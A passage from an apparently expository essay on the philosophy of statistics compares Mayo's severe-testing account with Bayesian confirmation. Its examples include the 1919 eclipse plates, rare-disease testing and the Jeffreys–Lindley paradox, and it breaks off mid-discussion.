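where e is the change of scale. The team's estimate of e from the same plates was 0.082, which makes α about 0.024, or 0.93 arcseconds. If the scale had changed only as much as the atmosphere and the Earth's motion would change it, e would be 0.020. Then α is 0.039, or 1.52 arcseconds. The same plates could therefore support Newton or come close to Einstein, depending on what the heat had done to the telescope, and the team had no separate measurement of that.

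For Einstein's centenary in 1979, staff of the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving plates in both directions with a modern machine. The astrograph's plates gave 1.55 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.34, and the 4-inch plates gave 1.90 with a standard error of 0.11. Kennefick infers that the 1919 team had probably misjudged the scale. On the new figures, the claim that the deflection exceeds 0.87 arcseconds has a severity of 0.98 on the discarded astrograph plates, slightly higher than on the Principe plates.

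Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody say that including the discarded result would not have changed the verdict in 1919. They give it an error of 0.9 arcseconds, and the three telescopes together then yield 1.90 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.16. With the error of 0.48 that Earman and Glymour used, the combined figure is 1.82, which is closer to Einstein's prediction than 1.90 is.

Their answer depends on treating the error as large. The figure of 0.48 is the spread of 18 results from the astrograph. If their errors had been independent, the standard error of their average would be only 0.48/√18, or 0.11. The astrograph would then outweigh both other telescopes, and the combined deflection would be about 1.2 arcseconds, several standard errors from either prediction. But averaging doesn't remove a distortion that affects every plate. The case for setting the plates aside therefore rests on the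 evidence that the heat had distorted them all, and the night-time notes and the change of focus are good evidence of that.

### Other causes of the bending

Even committed Newtonians soon accepted that starlight had shifted by about the amount Einstein predicted, but they disputed the cause. The physicist Harold Jeffreys pointed out that Einstein's explanation attributes all 1.75 arcseconds to gravity, so it would fail if something else produced a considerable part of the shift.

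Mayo follows the argument through the journals up to 1921. Alexander Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air and so bent the light. Eddington replied that this would have required a much larger drop in temperature than anyone had observed. H. F. Newall proposed that the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, had acted as a lens. Frederick Lindemann answered that a corona dense enough to do this would be far brighter than the real one, and would have burned up comets that passed through it. Oliver Lodge attributed the bending to changes in the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. His idea could also account for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but only if the same constant had a different value for each effect.

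These replies test the rival explanations severely without using numbers. Each rival cause, if strong enough to explain the eclipse results, would have left other traces, which observers had not found. Lodge had promised his explanation before the results were in, but that did not make it stronger.

According to the historian Stephen Brush, whom Mayo cites, physicists gave more weight to Mercury's orbit than to the bending of light observed during the eclipse, although they had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for decades. Einstein's theory adds 43 arcseconds a century to the drift expected under Newton's theory, and astronomers had measured an excess of 45, give or take 5. Newtonians had had plenty of time to explain this excess and had failed. The bending of light became comparably strong evidence only after they had tried and failed to explain that too.

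### What was well tested in 1919 and what was not

The eclipse observations severely tested the claim that light passing the Sun bends by more than the Newtonian amount. By Mayo's rule of subtracting two standard errors, the 4-inch result warrants the claim that the deflection exceeds 1.62 arcseconds, with a severity of about 0.98. By 1921, rival explanations had failed, which also gave good grounds for attributing the bending to gravity.

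The exact value of 1.75 was much less secure. The 95% confidence interval from the 4-inch plates runs from about 1.63 to 2.33, and a theory predicting 2.1 would have fitted those plates better than Einstein's. Earman and Glymour complained that Eddington had offered a false choice between three values. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that physicists had no other serious theory to consider. That explains why Einstein's theory won, but beating two rivals does not show that the deflection is exactly 1.75. The claim that the deflection exceeds 1.62, however, does not depend on which theories were available.

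The eclipse observations also left parts of general relativity untested. Eddington said they confirmed Einstein's law of gravitation, and he thought the law would survive even if physicists gave up the theory's general ideas about space and time. Physicists got a clear result on another prediction, that light loses frequency as it climbs out of a gravitational field, only in the 1960s.

Dyson waited for the eclipse of 1922 before he accepted that no hidden systematic error had spoiled the 1919 result. Measurements at later eclipses were hardly more precise. In the last attempt with ordinary telescopes, in the early 1970s, a University of Texas team measured a deflection of 1.66 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.19, about the same as the 4-inch telescope's in 1919. Kennefick relates that precise confirmation came from radio telescopes, which need no eclipse to follow quasars, distant radio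 sources, as they pass behind the Sun. By then physicists also had rival theories whose predictions were much closer to Einstein's.

### Which assumption to blame

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a theory in isolation. A theory yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments and conditions, so a false prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. The Sobral astrograph's measurement of 0.93 arcseconds contradicted Einstein's law combined with the assumption that the team had the scale right. Einstein's supporters could therefore attribute the mismatch to the telescope, while Newtonians could attribute it to his law.

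The hierarchy lets investigators check the auxiliary assumptions separately. Suppes insisted that the criteria for accepting a data model must not depend on how well it fits the theory, since their purpose is to show whether the experiment was well run. Judging the Sobral plates by their focus meets this condition. An observer can see that the star images are blurred without knowing whether light bends by 0.87 or 1.75 arcseconds, and the blur would have been an equally good reason to distrust the plates if they had matched Einstein's prediction.

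Worrall's rule against using the same data to build and support a claim would count against the astronomers, because they inferred the distorted mirror from the plates they wanted to explain. Mayo regards this as a fault in the rule. If the mirror had been sound, the star images would have looked alike on the eclipse and comparison plates, as they did with the 4-inch telescope. The procedure was therefore unlikely to lead the astronomers to conclude that a sound mirror was distorted. A physicist who blamed the instrument for every unwelcome result could not make this argument.

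But each check has its own assumptions. Eddington used night-time plates to fix his scale, then needed temperature records to argue that the same scale applied during the eclipse. In practice, a chain of checks ends at methods that people have tested many times for other purposes. The astronomers fitted their equations by least squares, which they already used to measure the distances of stars, a task that requires greater accuracy than the eclipse measurements did.

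The hierarchy moves Duhem's problem to smaller claims, which investigators can often test without relying on the theory in dispute. This does not solve the problem as a matter of logic, and when investigators have no such test, they cannot tell which claim is at fault. In 1919, for example, nobody could tell whether the heat had changed the astrograph's scale or only blurred its images, so the sound conclusion was that its plates supported neither theory.

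Investigators can also misuse these checks by looking for faults only in results they dislike. The Greenwich team examined the scale of the 4-inch plates at length, although those plates supported Einstein. The treatment of the Principe plates was less clearly impartial. Kennefick concedes that another astronomer might have discarded them, and that Eddington's hopes may have made him especially keen to get a result from them.

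### Data that nobody keeps

Observers at Sobral kept their bad plates, so others could measure them again 60 years later. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, usually cannot re-examine the events they reject, because about 40 million events occur each second and the computers can store only a tiny fraction of them. Karaca (2017), in *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation*, describes how ATLAS, one of the two experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012, selects events in three stages while the collisions are still going on. It mainly selects events with signs such as energetic photons and electrons, which physicists expect from the decay of the Higgs boson or of particles that other theories predict.

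Karaca argues that Suppes and Mayo treat data collection as a black box, and proposes adding a *model of data acquisition* that states the rules for selecting data. In the hierarchy, the experimental model links theory to data. At ATLAS, however, experimenters also use the theories under test to help choose which data to record. Mayo could reply that her lowest level already covers how experimenters generate data, but that level is described too generally for them to know what to check in this case.

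Well-known processes also produce energetic photons, so selecting them does not bias the test in favour of the Higgs boson. But the selection limits what physicists can conclude from finding nothing. If the selection rules discarded the signs of a new particle, the absence of those signs from the stored data would be no evidence against the particle. Physicists cannot recover discarded events, so they have to test the rules before the run, for example on simulated collisions. *A Network Account of Models in High Energy Physics Experiments* expands Suppes's hierarchy into a network of theoretical, experimental and simulation models. The hierarchy remains as the part that leads from stored data to a verdict on the hypothesis.

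The philosophers Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker propose a different amendment: judging a data model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. The Principe result is adequate for showing that light bends, barely adequate for choosing between Newton and Einstein, and useless for measuring the deflection to within a few per cent. Some later critics of the eclipse results confuse these purposes. In 1988 Stephen Hawking wrote that the errors in 1919 had been as large as the effect. The standard error of the 4-inch result was about a tenth of the effect, too large for a precise measurement but small enough to rule out the Newtonian value.

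## The Bayesian account: trust as probability given the evidence

Bayesians think that someone who has to rely on a claim needs to know how probable it is. On the Principe plates, the claim that light bends by more than the Newtonian amount has a severity of 0.95, but this does not make the claim 95% probable. Suppose a repair at the water plant costs $10,000 and would prevent $100,000 of damage if the water is too warm. On average, the repair pays for itself if the probability that the water is too warm exceeds 10%. A severity can't replace that probability in the calculation, because it describes how the test would behave if the claim were false.

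In *Confirmation and Induction*, Sprenger gives this link to action as one reason to measure confirmation by probability. Another is that scientists already use probability to describe measurement errors and state forecasts. Hartmann and Sprenger (2010) argue in *Bayesian Epistemology* that the same mathematics can represent degrees of belief, changes of belief and confirmation.

Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with one another. *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, 2010) discusses the usual argument for this, the "Dutch Book". Suppose someone is 79% sure that the tea taster has skill and 30% sure that she is guessing. He should then be willing to pay 79 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she has skill, and 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she is guessing. The two tickets cost him $1.09 and together pay $1 whether she has skill or is guessing,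 so he loses 9 cents either way. People whose beliefs obey the rules of probability avoid such sure losses, although their beliefs may still be badly wrong.

### Why a surprising success confirms more

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If H entails E, then P(E | H) = 1 and the theorem reduces to

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

A correct prediction therefore raises the probability of H unless E was already certain, and raises it more the less probable E was. Suppose H starts with a probability of 10%. If E had a probability of 80%, observing E raises the probability of H to only 12.5%. If E had a probability of 20%, the probability of H rises to 50%. Okasha and Thébault, in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?*, quote several Bayesians who count this result in favour of their approach, including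 Colin Howson and Peter Urbach. Scientists often test a theory by checking its consequences, and Bayes' theorem explains why and when this is reasonable.

The probability of E has two parts, since E can come about whether H is true or false:

P(E) = P(H) + P(E | not H) × (1 − P(H))

In the example, if H is false, E has a probability of 78% in the unsurprising case and 11% in the surprising one. So a success is surprising when it would have been improbable if the hypothesis were false. This is close to condition S2 of the severity requirement, and it follows from Bayes' theorem without a separate principle about testing.

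Meehl's two rain forecasters show how large the difference can be. One predicts three rainy days, and the other also names the days. If each day independently has a 10% chance of rain, someone without skill would succeed with the vaguer forecast 24% of the time and with the precise one about once in 17,200 attempts. If a skilled forecaster always succeeds, the Bayes factor for skill against luck is 4.2 after a success with the vaguer forecast and 17,200 after a success with the precise one. The second figure is 4,060 times the first because there are 4,060 equally probable patterns with three rainy days.

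Okasha and Thébault point out a limit to the argument. Suppose five guests leave a party, and the theory is that each has taken someone else's hat. If all 120 ways of distributing the hats are equally probable, the theory starts with a probability of 37%. An observer who learns only that the first four guests have the wrong hats should raise this to 83%. But if the observer learns that guests 1 and 2 have swapped hats, and so have guests 3 and 4, then the fifth guest must have the right hat. The theory is therefore false, even though its prediction about the first four came true. Bayesians must update on everything they learn, and scientists usually learn more than the theory predicted.

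### How probable, and how much more probable

In the first years of general relativity, many physicists agreed that observations had confirmed the theory well but did not think it very probable. Sprenger uses this case to distinguish a theory's posterior probability from how much the evidence has raised that probability. If "confirmed" meant "highly probable", an observation that lowered a theory's probability from 99% to 95% could still confirm it.

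Bayesians have proposed several measures of the increase, and these can disagree. The table shows four of them for the student who identifies five cups of tea out of five, using three prior probabilities that she has skill.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior minus prior | Posterior divided by prior | Share of the remaining doubt removed | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 0.06 | 7.1 | 6% | 7.6 |
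| 33% | 79% | 0.46 | 2.4 | 69% | 7.6 |
| 90% | 98.6% | 0.09 | 1.1 | 86% | 7.6 |

The cups confirm skill most for the person who started at 33% if confirmation is measured by subtraction, for the person who started at 1% if it is measured by division, and for the person who started at 90% if it is measured by the share of doubt removed. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, notes that subtraction can never show strong confirmation when the prior is high, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Fitelson (2022), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, warns that many Bayesian arguments depend on the choice of measure.

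Sprenger reports theorems that derive each of these measures from two shared assumptions and one distinctive assumption. For the Bayes factor, the distinctive assumption is that extra information should not change the support for a claim if it leaves the probability of the data unchanged, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Dividing posterior by prior has the awkward consequence that the claim that the student has skill gets the same support as the claim that she has skill and the star Sirius is a giant light bulb, because her results with the cups are equally probable under both. The other measures give less support to the claim that includes the light bulb. Severity also counts against that claim, since the student would have done just as well with the tea if Sirius were an ordinary star.

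The Bayes factor is the only measure in the table that is the same for all three people, because it measures the evidence from the cups separately from what anyone believed beforehand. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2013), Mayo treats such measures as a third category, distinct from how probable a claim is and how well someone has probed it. Such measures reflect how strongly the hypothesis would have led us to expect the data.

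### Bayesian definitions of severity

In their analysis of severe tests, Bandyopadhyay and Brittan distinguish *confirmation*, which concerns how far data justify belief in a hypothesis, from *evidence*, which compares how probable two hypotheses make the data. They think an account of severity needs both. A person who is initially 1% confident of skill has fairly good evidence for it after five cups but should still doubt it. Someone who starts at 90% and sees one right answer ends at 93%, although the evidence is very weak (a Bayes factor of 1.5). Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesianism, compared people who judge by evidence alone to someone who reads a balance without checking that its arms are equally long.

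*The Certainty Bound* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the power of a test divided by its significance level. This is the factor by which a significant result multiplies the prior odds. For the test with fifteen cups and twelve right answers required, it is 46% divided by 1.8%, or about 26. The paper calls the measure only "severity-like", because it doesn't specify which error the test probes. Like power, it has the same value for twelve right answers as for fifteen.

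Van Dongen and colleagues propose, more ambitiously, that severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. On their account, a severe test compares hypotheses that make specific and sharply different predictions, so it can be expected to produce strong evidence one way or the other.

To see why specific predictions matter, suppose the student tastes 20 cups and gets 15 right. According to a sharp hypothesis, she is right exactly three quarters of the time. According to a vague one, her success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable. Both fit the result, since the vague hypothesis also allows a rate of three quarters. But the vague hypothesis gives each of the 21 possible scores the same probability, 1/21, or 4.8%. The sharp hypothesis gives 15 right answers a probability of

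C(20, 15) × (3/4)¹⁵ × (1/4)⁵ = 20.2%

The Bayes factor in favour of the sharp hypothesis is therefore 20.2/4.8, or about 4.2. Robert (2011), in *Error and Inference*, describes Bayes factors as automatic versions of Occam's razor because they penalise flexibility without a separate rule. The penalty arises because a hypothesis that allows many results can give each only a small probability.

| Right answers out of 20 | Probability under the sharp hypothesis | Probability under the vague hypothesis | Bayes factor, sharp against vague |
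| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.21 |
| 12 | 6.1% | 4.8% | 1.3 |
| 15 | 20.2% | 4.8% | 4.2 |
| 18 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.07 |

The sharp hypothesis does better only for scores from 12 to 18. Its advocate takes a risk, and the Bayes factor measures both the gain if the prediction succeeds and the loss if it fails.

Van Dongen and colleagues measure the strength of evidence that an experiment can be expected to give by the *expected absolute log Bayes factor*:

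E|log BF| = Σ P(y) × |log BF(y)|

The sum runs over every possible result y, and P(y) is the probability of that result under the two hypotheses, averaged using their priors as weights. Because of the absolute value, evidence against a hypothesis counts as much as equally strong evidence for it. If two hypotheses make the same predictions, every Bayes factor is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the experiment has no value as a test between them.

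Their main example is an imaginary trial of two treatments for trauma in veterans. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of treatment A below 50% and that of B above 50%. A specific one puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates. With 20 patients per treatment, the expected value is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one.

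Suppose 5 patients then recover on A and 15 on B, which fits both hypotheses. The Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor could never exceed 4, however many patients joined the trial. The specific hypothesis covers 1% of the pairs, so its Bayes factor could reach 100. Even with four patients per treatment, one recovering on A and three on B, its Bayes factor is 4.4, higher than the 3.9 for the vague hypothesis with 20 patients per treatment.

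These rewards depend on how someone specifies the vague hypothesis. If the tea taster gets 18 cups right, the Bayes factor is 1.4 in favour of the sharp hypothesis. But if the vague hypothesis allows only rates between one half and 1, again equally probable, the same 18 cups give a Bayes factor of 1.4 in favour of the vague hypothesis. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that changing the scale of a prior can reverse the verdict in this way in a standard model. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that a prior expresses what a theory predicts, so scientists should have to think about it and state it. That is a good answer when the theory determines the prior, but otherwise the verdict may depend on an arbitrary choice.

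Some Bayesians also want to control errors. Before an experiment, they can calculate how often it would give misleading evidence, for example a Bayes factor of more than 3 for the wrong hypothesis. In one comparison of two groups of 36 people, with a moderate real effect, 9.6% of results would be misleading and 55.1% would be inconclusive. With 190 people per group, the figures fall to 0.2% and 1%. On their reinterpretation of Mayo's principle, there is evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor in its favour is high enough and misleading evidence for it would be improbable if its competitor were true.

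### One rival or all of them

Mayo objects that a "competitor" may be only one of the ways in which the claim might be false, while condition S2 covers all of them. She uses the term "non-exhaustive contrastivism" for the fallacy of taking data as good evidence for a claim because they fit it much better than they fit a chosen rival.

Mayo objects that van Dongen and colleagues count a single white swan as a stringent test of "90% of swans are white". Because the swan refutes "all swans are black", the Bayes factor against that rival is infinite, but Mayo points out that it would remain infinite if only 30% of the observed swans were white. If 3 swans out of 10 were white, the data would still rule out "all swans are black", but they would be about 30,000 times more probable under the hypothesis that 30% of swans are white than under the 90% hypothesis. A Bayesian who considered only the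 90% and all-black hypotheses would assign a probability of 1 to the 90% hypothesis, even though it fits the data very badly.

The eclipse shows the same problem with a real result. Van Dongen and colleagues cite it as an exemplary test between sharply different predictions. If the 4-inch telescope's errors were normally distributed, its measurement of 1.98 arcseconds was about 80 million times as probable under Einstein's prediction as under the Newtonian one. Yet the measurement would have been 1.8 times as probable under a prediction of 2.1 arcseconds as under Einstein's, so even this huge Bayes factor does not single out Einstein's value.

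Mayo accepts that Bayes factors control errors in one special case, when two exact hypotheses are chosen in advance and one of them must be true. A Bayes factor of 100 or more for the false hypothesis then occurs at most 1% of the time, but investigators are seldom in that position. She also argues that van Dongen and colleagues cannot use their condition on misleading evidence once the data are in, because they accept a consequence of the likelihood principle, that the Bayes factor then contains all the evidence.

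Bayesians answer that every test, including Mayo's, compares rival hypotheses. Van Dongen and colleagues note that improbable data are no reason to reject a theory unless some rival makes them more probable. Robert adds that nobody can calculate what would happen "if H were false" without a model for that case, so the severity requirement also needs a defined alternative to the hypothesis H. He sees no reason why a Bayes factor could not meet that requirement. He also thinks it self-defeating to demand that the alternative include every conceivable rival, since some model always fits the data perfectly.

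Mayo responds that her alternative is the claim's denial within the statistical model. In the swan example, that means every other possible proportion of white swans. A Bayesian can use this alternative too. If all proportions from 0 to 1 are equally probable under the alternative, one white swan gives a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favour of the 90% hypothesis, which is very weak evidence. With 3 white swans out of 10, the Bayes factor is about 10,000 to 1 against it. Mayo says that the fallacy affects tests based on Bayes factors, not Bayesian inference in general.

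The swan example shows that a badly chosen rival makes a bad test, and Bayesians can avoid choosing one. But if they use the claim's whole denial as the alternative, they must weight each way the claim could be false, and averaging over all of them can hide a close rival. Severity needs no weights because it uses the alternative hardest to distinguish from the claim. For the claim that more than 80% of swans are white, that alternative is exactly 80%. One white swan gives the claim a severity of only 0.20, because if exactly 80% were white, the swan would have been black 20% of the time. It takes 14 white swans in a row to bring the severity above 0.95. Van Dongen and colleagues agree that this comparison would need a large sample. In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about whether a tester may leave out most of the alternatives. Neither calculation covers the catch-all, the possibility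 that the truth lies outside the model.

A test also does not always need a rival hypothesis that anyone believes. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a measure called an *e-value*, which can be read as the payout from a $1 bet against a hypothesis. The terms of the bet are set so that the expected payout is at most $1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of a payout of $100 or more is at most 1%, so a payout that large is evidence against the hypothesis.

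In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that a computer's random number generator produces bits like tosses of a fair coin. A tester runs the bits through the file-compression program zip. If the bits are random, zip will shorten them by 20 bits or more at most once in about a million attempts, so a file that shrinks by that much is strong evidence against randomness. Mathematically, there is a rival distribution that gives higher probability to files that zip can shorten, but nobody thinks it produced the bits.

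This undercuts the claim that a theory can fail only against a serious competitor, but it doesn't show that a theory can gain support without one. A bettor who makes a $1 bet that always returns $1 will win nothing even if the hypothesis is false, and zip may fail to compress a file whose pattern it cannot detect. Before treating a failure to compress as evidence of randomness, the tester has to say which patterns zip would probably have detected.

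## When a claim is well tested but improbable, or probable but poorly tested

In the water plant example, severity equals posterior probability if every temperature was equally probable beforehand. If some temperatures were more probable than others, one can be near 0 and the other near 1. In 1997 the philosopher Colin Howson used a case of this kind to argue that Mayo's account is wrong.

### A positive test for a rare disease

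A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test for it gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who do not. Someone picked at random tests positive. Of every 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of these test positive. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people. The probability that this person is ill is therefore

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. People who answer 95% commit the *base-rate fallacy*: they ignore how rare the disease is.

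Howson argued that the severity requirement has this fallacy built in. The positive result agrees with the claim that the person is ill, which satisfies S1. If the person were healthy, the test would have come out negative 95% of the time, which satisfies S2. The claim passes with a severity of 0.95, yet a doctor who inferred illness from every positive result would be wrong 98% of the time. A more accurate test doesn't remove the problem if the disease is also rarer. In a version by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, only one healthy person in 50,000 tests positive, but the disease affects one person in ten million. Someone who tests positive then has a 0.4% probability of being ill.

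Mayo replied that "this person is ill" is not a statistical hypothesis, because it describes the outcome of a random draw, like "this ball is red". A statistical hypothesis describes the process behind the draws, like the proportion of red balls in the urn. If the draw is random and the proportion is known, a severe tester calculates the same 2% probability as anyone else. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, gives an example of a statistical hypothesis, that at most 5% of the people who test positive have the disease. Testing it would take a large sample of people, and the error probabilities would depend on its size.

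Dethier examines the dispute in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* and finds Mayo "clearly correct" on this point. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all reserved their tests for problems without an agreed prior probability, and modern textbooks still define a hypothesis as a claim about a population. Howson had applied the method to a case that its own rules exclude. Dethier compares this to calling logic unsound because of what it yields for strings of symbols that are not sentences.

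Howson had anticipated this reply and objected that any hypothesis can be treated mathematically as a random variable. Dethier grants this but argues that the cases differ in what people know. Everyone can accept one in 1,000 as the prior probability of the disease, but most scientific hypotheses have no prior probability that everyone can accept.

That is a better defence than the rule about what counts as a hypothesis. Mayo applies severity to single cases, such as the claim that she gained four pounds on a trip, so she can hardly exclude the patient for being a single case. But neither side recommends ignoring a reliable base rate when one exists, since that throws away information.

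### What a severe test has to do with belief

Achinstein asks, without accusing anyone of a fallacy, how passing a severe test can be a good reason to believe a claim that may still have a probability of 2%. In his view, a good reason requires a high posterior probability, which error probabilities don't supply.

Mayo answers that scientists want to know how well a hypothesis has been tested, not how probable it is. Dethier thinks this view has more support than she claims, and uses lotteries to explain why. Suppose John holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. The probability that his ticket has lost is 99.99%, but many philosophers deny that he knows it has lost, because he would believe the same thing if it had won. In Dethier's version, John decides to throw his ticket away if more than 10,000 have been sold. This rule will almost always be right in a large lottery, but within any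 one lottery it gives the same result for the winning ticket as for the others.

"This ticket has lost" is highly probable but has passed no test. Its severity is zero because John's method would have given the same answer if the claim were false. Checking the published winning number would test it properly. Dethier concludes that if knowledge requires beliefs that would have been different had the facts been different, then error probabilities measure something knowledge needs. Achinstein's premise that posterior probability is what we care about would then need an argument, and nobody has supplied one.

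This rescues severity from the charge of irrelevance, but a doctor deciding whether to start a dangerous treatment still needs the 2%.

### The student from Fewready

Mayo presents her own counterexample in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*. Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a readiness test, which we can assume has the same 5% error rates as the medical test. A Bayesian who uses the town's rate as the prior concludes that Isaac is 2% likely to be ready. If he had failed, the probability would have been about one in 19,000. Either way the Bayesian believes that he is unready, so Mayo objects that the analysis had little or no chance of finding evidence of his readiness even if he was ready.

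She then moves him to Fewdeficient Town, where readiness is common. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 students there are ready. A student there who fails the test still has a 98% probability of being ready, while Isaac had a 2% probability after passing it in his original town.

Mayo calls it a fallacy to go from "one student in 1,000 is ready" to "the probability that Isaac is ready is one in 1,000". Achinstein accepts this for probabilities that are relative frequencies, but says that by probability he means how reasonable a belief is. Corey, a commenter on Mayo's post, illustrated the difficulty with a ball drawn at random from 1,000, ten of them red, and covered before anyone looks. Is it a fallacy to say that the probability of red is one in 100? Mayo answered that the probability of drawing a red ball differs from the probability of a hypothesis about the ball drawn. But one in 100 is plainly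 the right figure for anyone who has to bet on the covered ball.

The better objection is that nobody drew Isaac at random. He is a particular student who sat an exam, and students who sit it may be better prepared than their neighbours. Spanos makes the same point about a patient who asks for a medical test. People who ask may well have symptoms, so the rate of disease in the whole population does not apply to them.

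Dethier doubts that the example will convert anyone. Statisticians who choose their tools case by case may find it compelling, especially since address is often a proxy for race in the United States, and a prior based on it can carry racial bias into the decision. Committed Bayesians will reply that bad premises lead to bad conclusions in any logic. They could also give Isaac a more neutral prior, but Dethier thinks that would concede Mayo's point.

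A Bayesian can also ask for more evidence. If Isaac passes two independent tests of the same quality, his probability of being ready rises to 27%. After three it is 87%, and after four it is 99%. Enough evidence about Isaac outweighs the low rate of readiness in his town, though it may be unfair that he has to pass more tests than a student from elsewhere.

### How strong a test has to be

*The Certainty Bound* works out how much evidence a given prior requires. It uses the ratio of power to significance level, which it calls leverage. To raise a claim from a prior probability π to a posterior probability of at least τ, a test needs

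leverage ≥ τ/(1 − τ) × (1 − π)/π

Isaac's test has a leverage of 0.95/0.05, or 19, which is just enough to raise a prior of 50% to a posterior probability of 95%. To reach the same posterior, a prior of 10% requires a leverage of 171, a prior of 1% requires 1,881, and Isaac's prior requires 18,981. The leverages of independent tests multiply, so three passes give him 6,859 and four give him 130,321.

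Enlarging the sample helps only up to a point if the significance level stays the same. Power can't exceed 1, so at the 5% level leverage (power divided by the significance level) can't exceed 20. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, at most 69% of the significant findings will be true, however large the studies are. Geneticists got past this limit by lowering the significance level. The paper attributes the failure of early single-gene studies partly to testing at 5%. Whole-genome studies use a level of 5 in 100 million, which gives them a leverage of 16 million at 80% power. A significant result is then 95% likely to be true even if only one in 840,000 of the tested variants has a real effect.

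These limits apply to someone who learns only whether a result was significant. A Bayesian who uses the full data can learn more. The formula also needs a prior, which *The Certainty Bound* concedes nobody can observe directly for a field of research. The paper assumes that in psychology before its recent reforms, 10% of tested hypotheses were true and the typical power was 35%. These figures imply that 36% of significant findings would replicate, which is what the Open Science Collaboration found when it repeated 100 studies. But a prior of 15% with a power of 25% implies 38%, so the match is only weak evidence that the prior was 10%.

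The inequality is more useful when solved for the prior, because investigators then don't have to estimate it. A test with a power of 80% and a significance level of 0.5% has a leverage of 160, so a significant result gives a posterior of at least 95% only if the prior was at least 10.6%. Investigators can report that threshold and let readers decide whether their own prior was lower.

That helps with models that have no known base rate. A hospital can count how many people have a disease, but nobody has recorded what proportion of epidemic models, or of world models for safety proofs, were right. The base rate is also unknown in a dispute over the *no-miracles argument*, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses Howson's charge that this argument, too, commits the base-rate fallacy.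 But nobody has measured what proportion of all theories are true, so there is no known base rate to ignore.

Howson's example therefore can't show that a severely tested model is probably false. How sceptical to be at the start is still a matter of judgement, but a sceptic can use the leverage formula to work out how much testing to ask for. That calculation depends on the test having real power to detect the ways the model might be wrong.

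### The same p-value from more and more data

Severity and probability can also conflict where there is no population to draw from, as in the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. It is named after Harold Jeffreys, who built his Bayesian tests around it in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley, who drew attention to it in 1957.

Suppose the staff at the water plant want to know whether the mean temperature is *exactly* 150 degrees. A Bayesian gives this a prior probability of one half. The other half goes to all other temperatures, in a normal distribution centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the same as that of a single reading. If the mean of n readings lies t standard errors from 150, the Bayes factor in favour of exactly 150 is, in the form given by *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025),

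B = √(1 + n) × exp(−½t² / (1 + 1/n))

If t stays at 2 as n grows, the two-sided p-value stays at 4.6%, so a tester at the 5% level rejects 150 at every n. The last two columns of the table give the smallest and largest excess over 150 that the staff can claim, each with a severity of 0.95.

| Readings | Sample mean | Bayes factor for exactly 150 | Posterior probability of exactly 150 | Excess is at least | Excess is at most |
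| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 152 | 1.4 | 58% | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 150.2 | 13.5 | 93% | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 150.02 | 135 | 99.3% | 0.0036 | 0.036 |

With a million readings, the tester rejects a value that the Bayesian is 99.3% sure of.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) explains the Bayes factor as the product of two effects. The temperature that fits best is the sample mean, and when it is two standard errors from 150, it makes the data 7.4 times as probable as 150 does, whatever the sample size. But the alternative as a whole is also subject to the usual Bayesian penalty for vagueness, here called the "Ockham factor". With large samples this penalty is roughly the standard error divided by the width of the prior. For a million readings that is 0.01/10, or one in 1,000, so the Bayes factor in favor of 150 is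 about 1,000/7.4, or 135.

*What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (2025) points out that Lindley kept the prior fixed and increased the sample, as in the table, although people often describe the paradox as a problem of vague priors.

### What severity adds, and what the spike assumes

*Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Spanos, 2019) responds by assessing severity. For a given p-value, a larger sample warrants only a smaller discrepancy. With a million readings, the staff can claim an excess of only 0.0036 degrees and can rule out one of more than 0.036 degrees.

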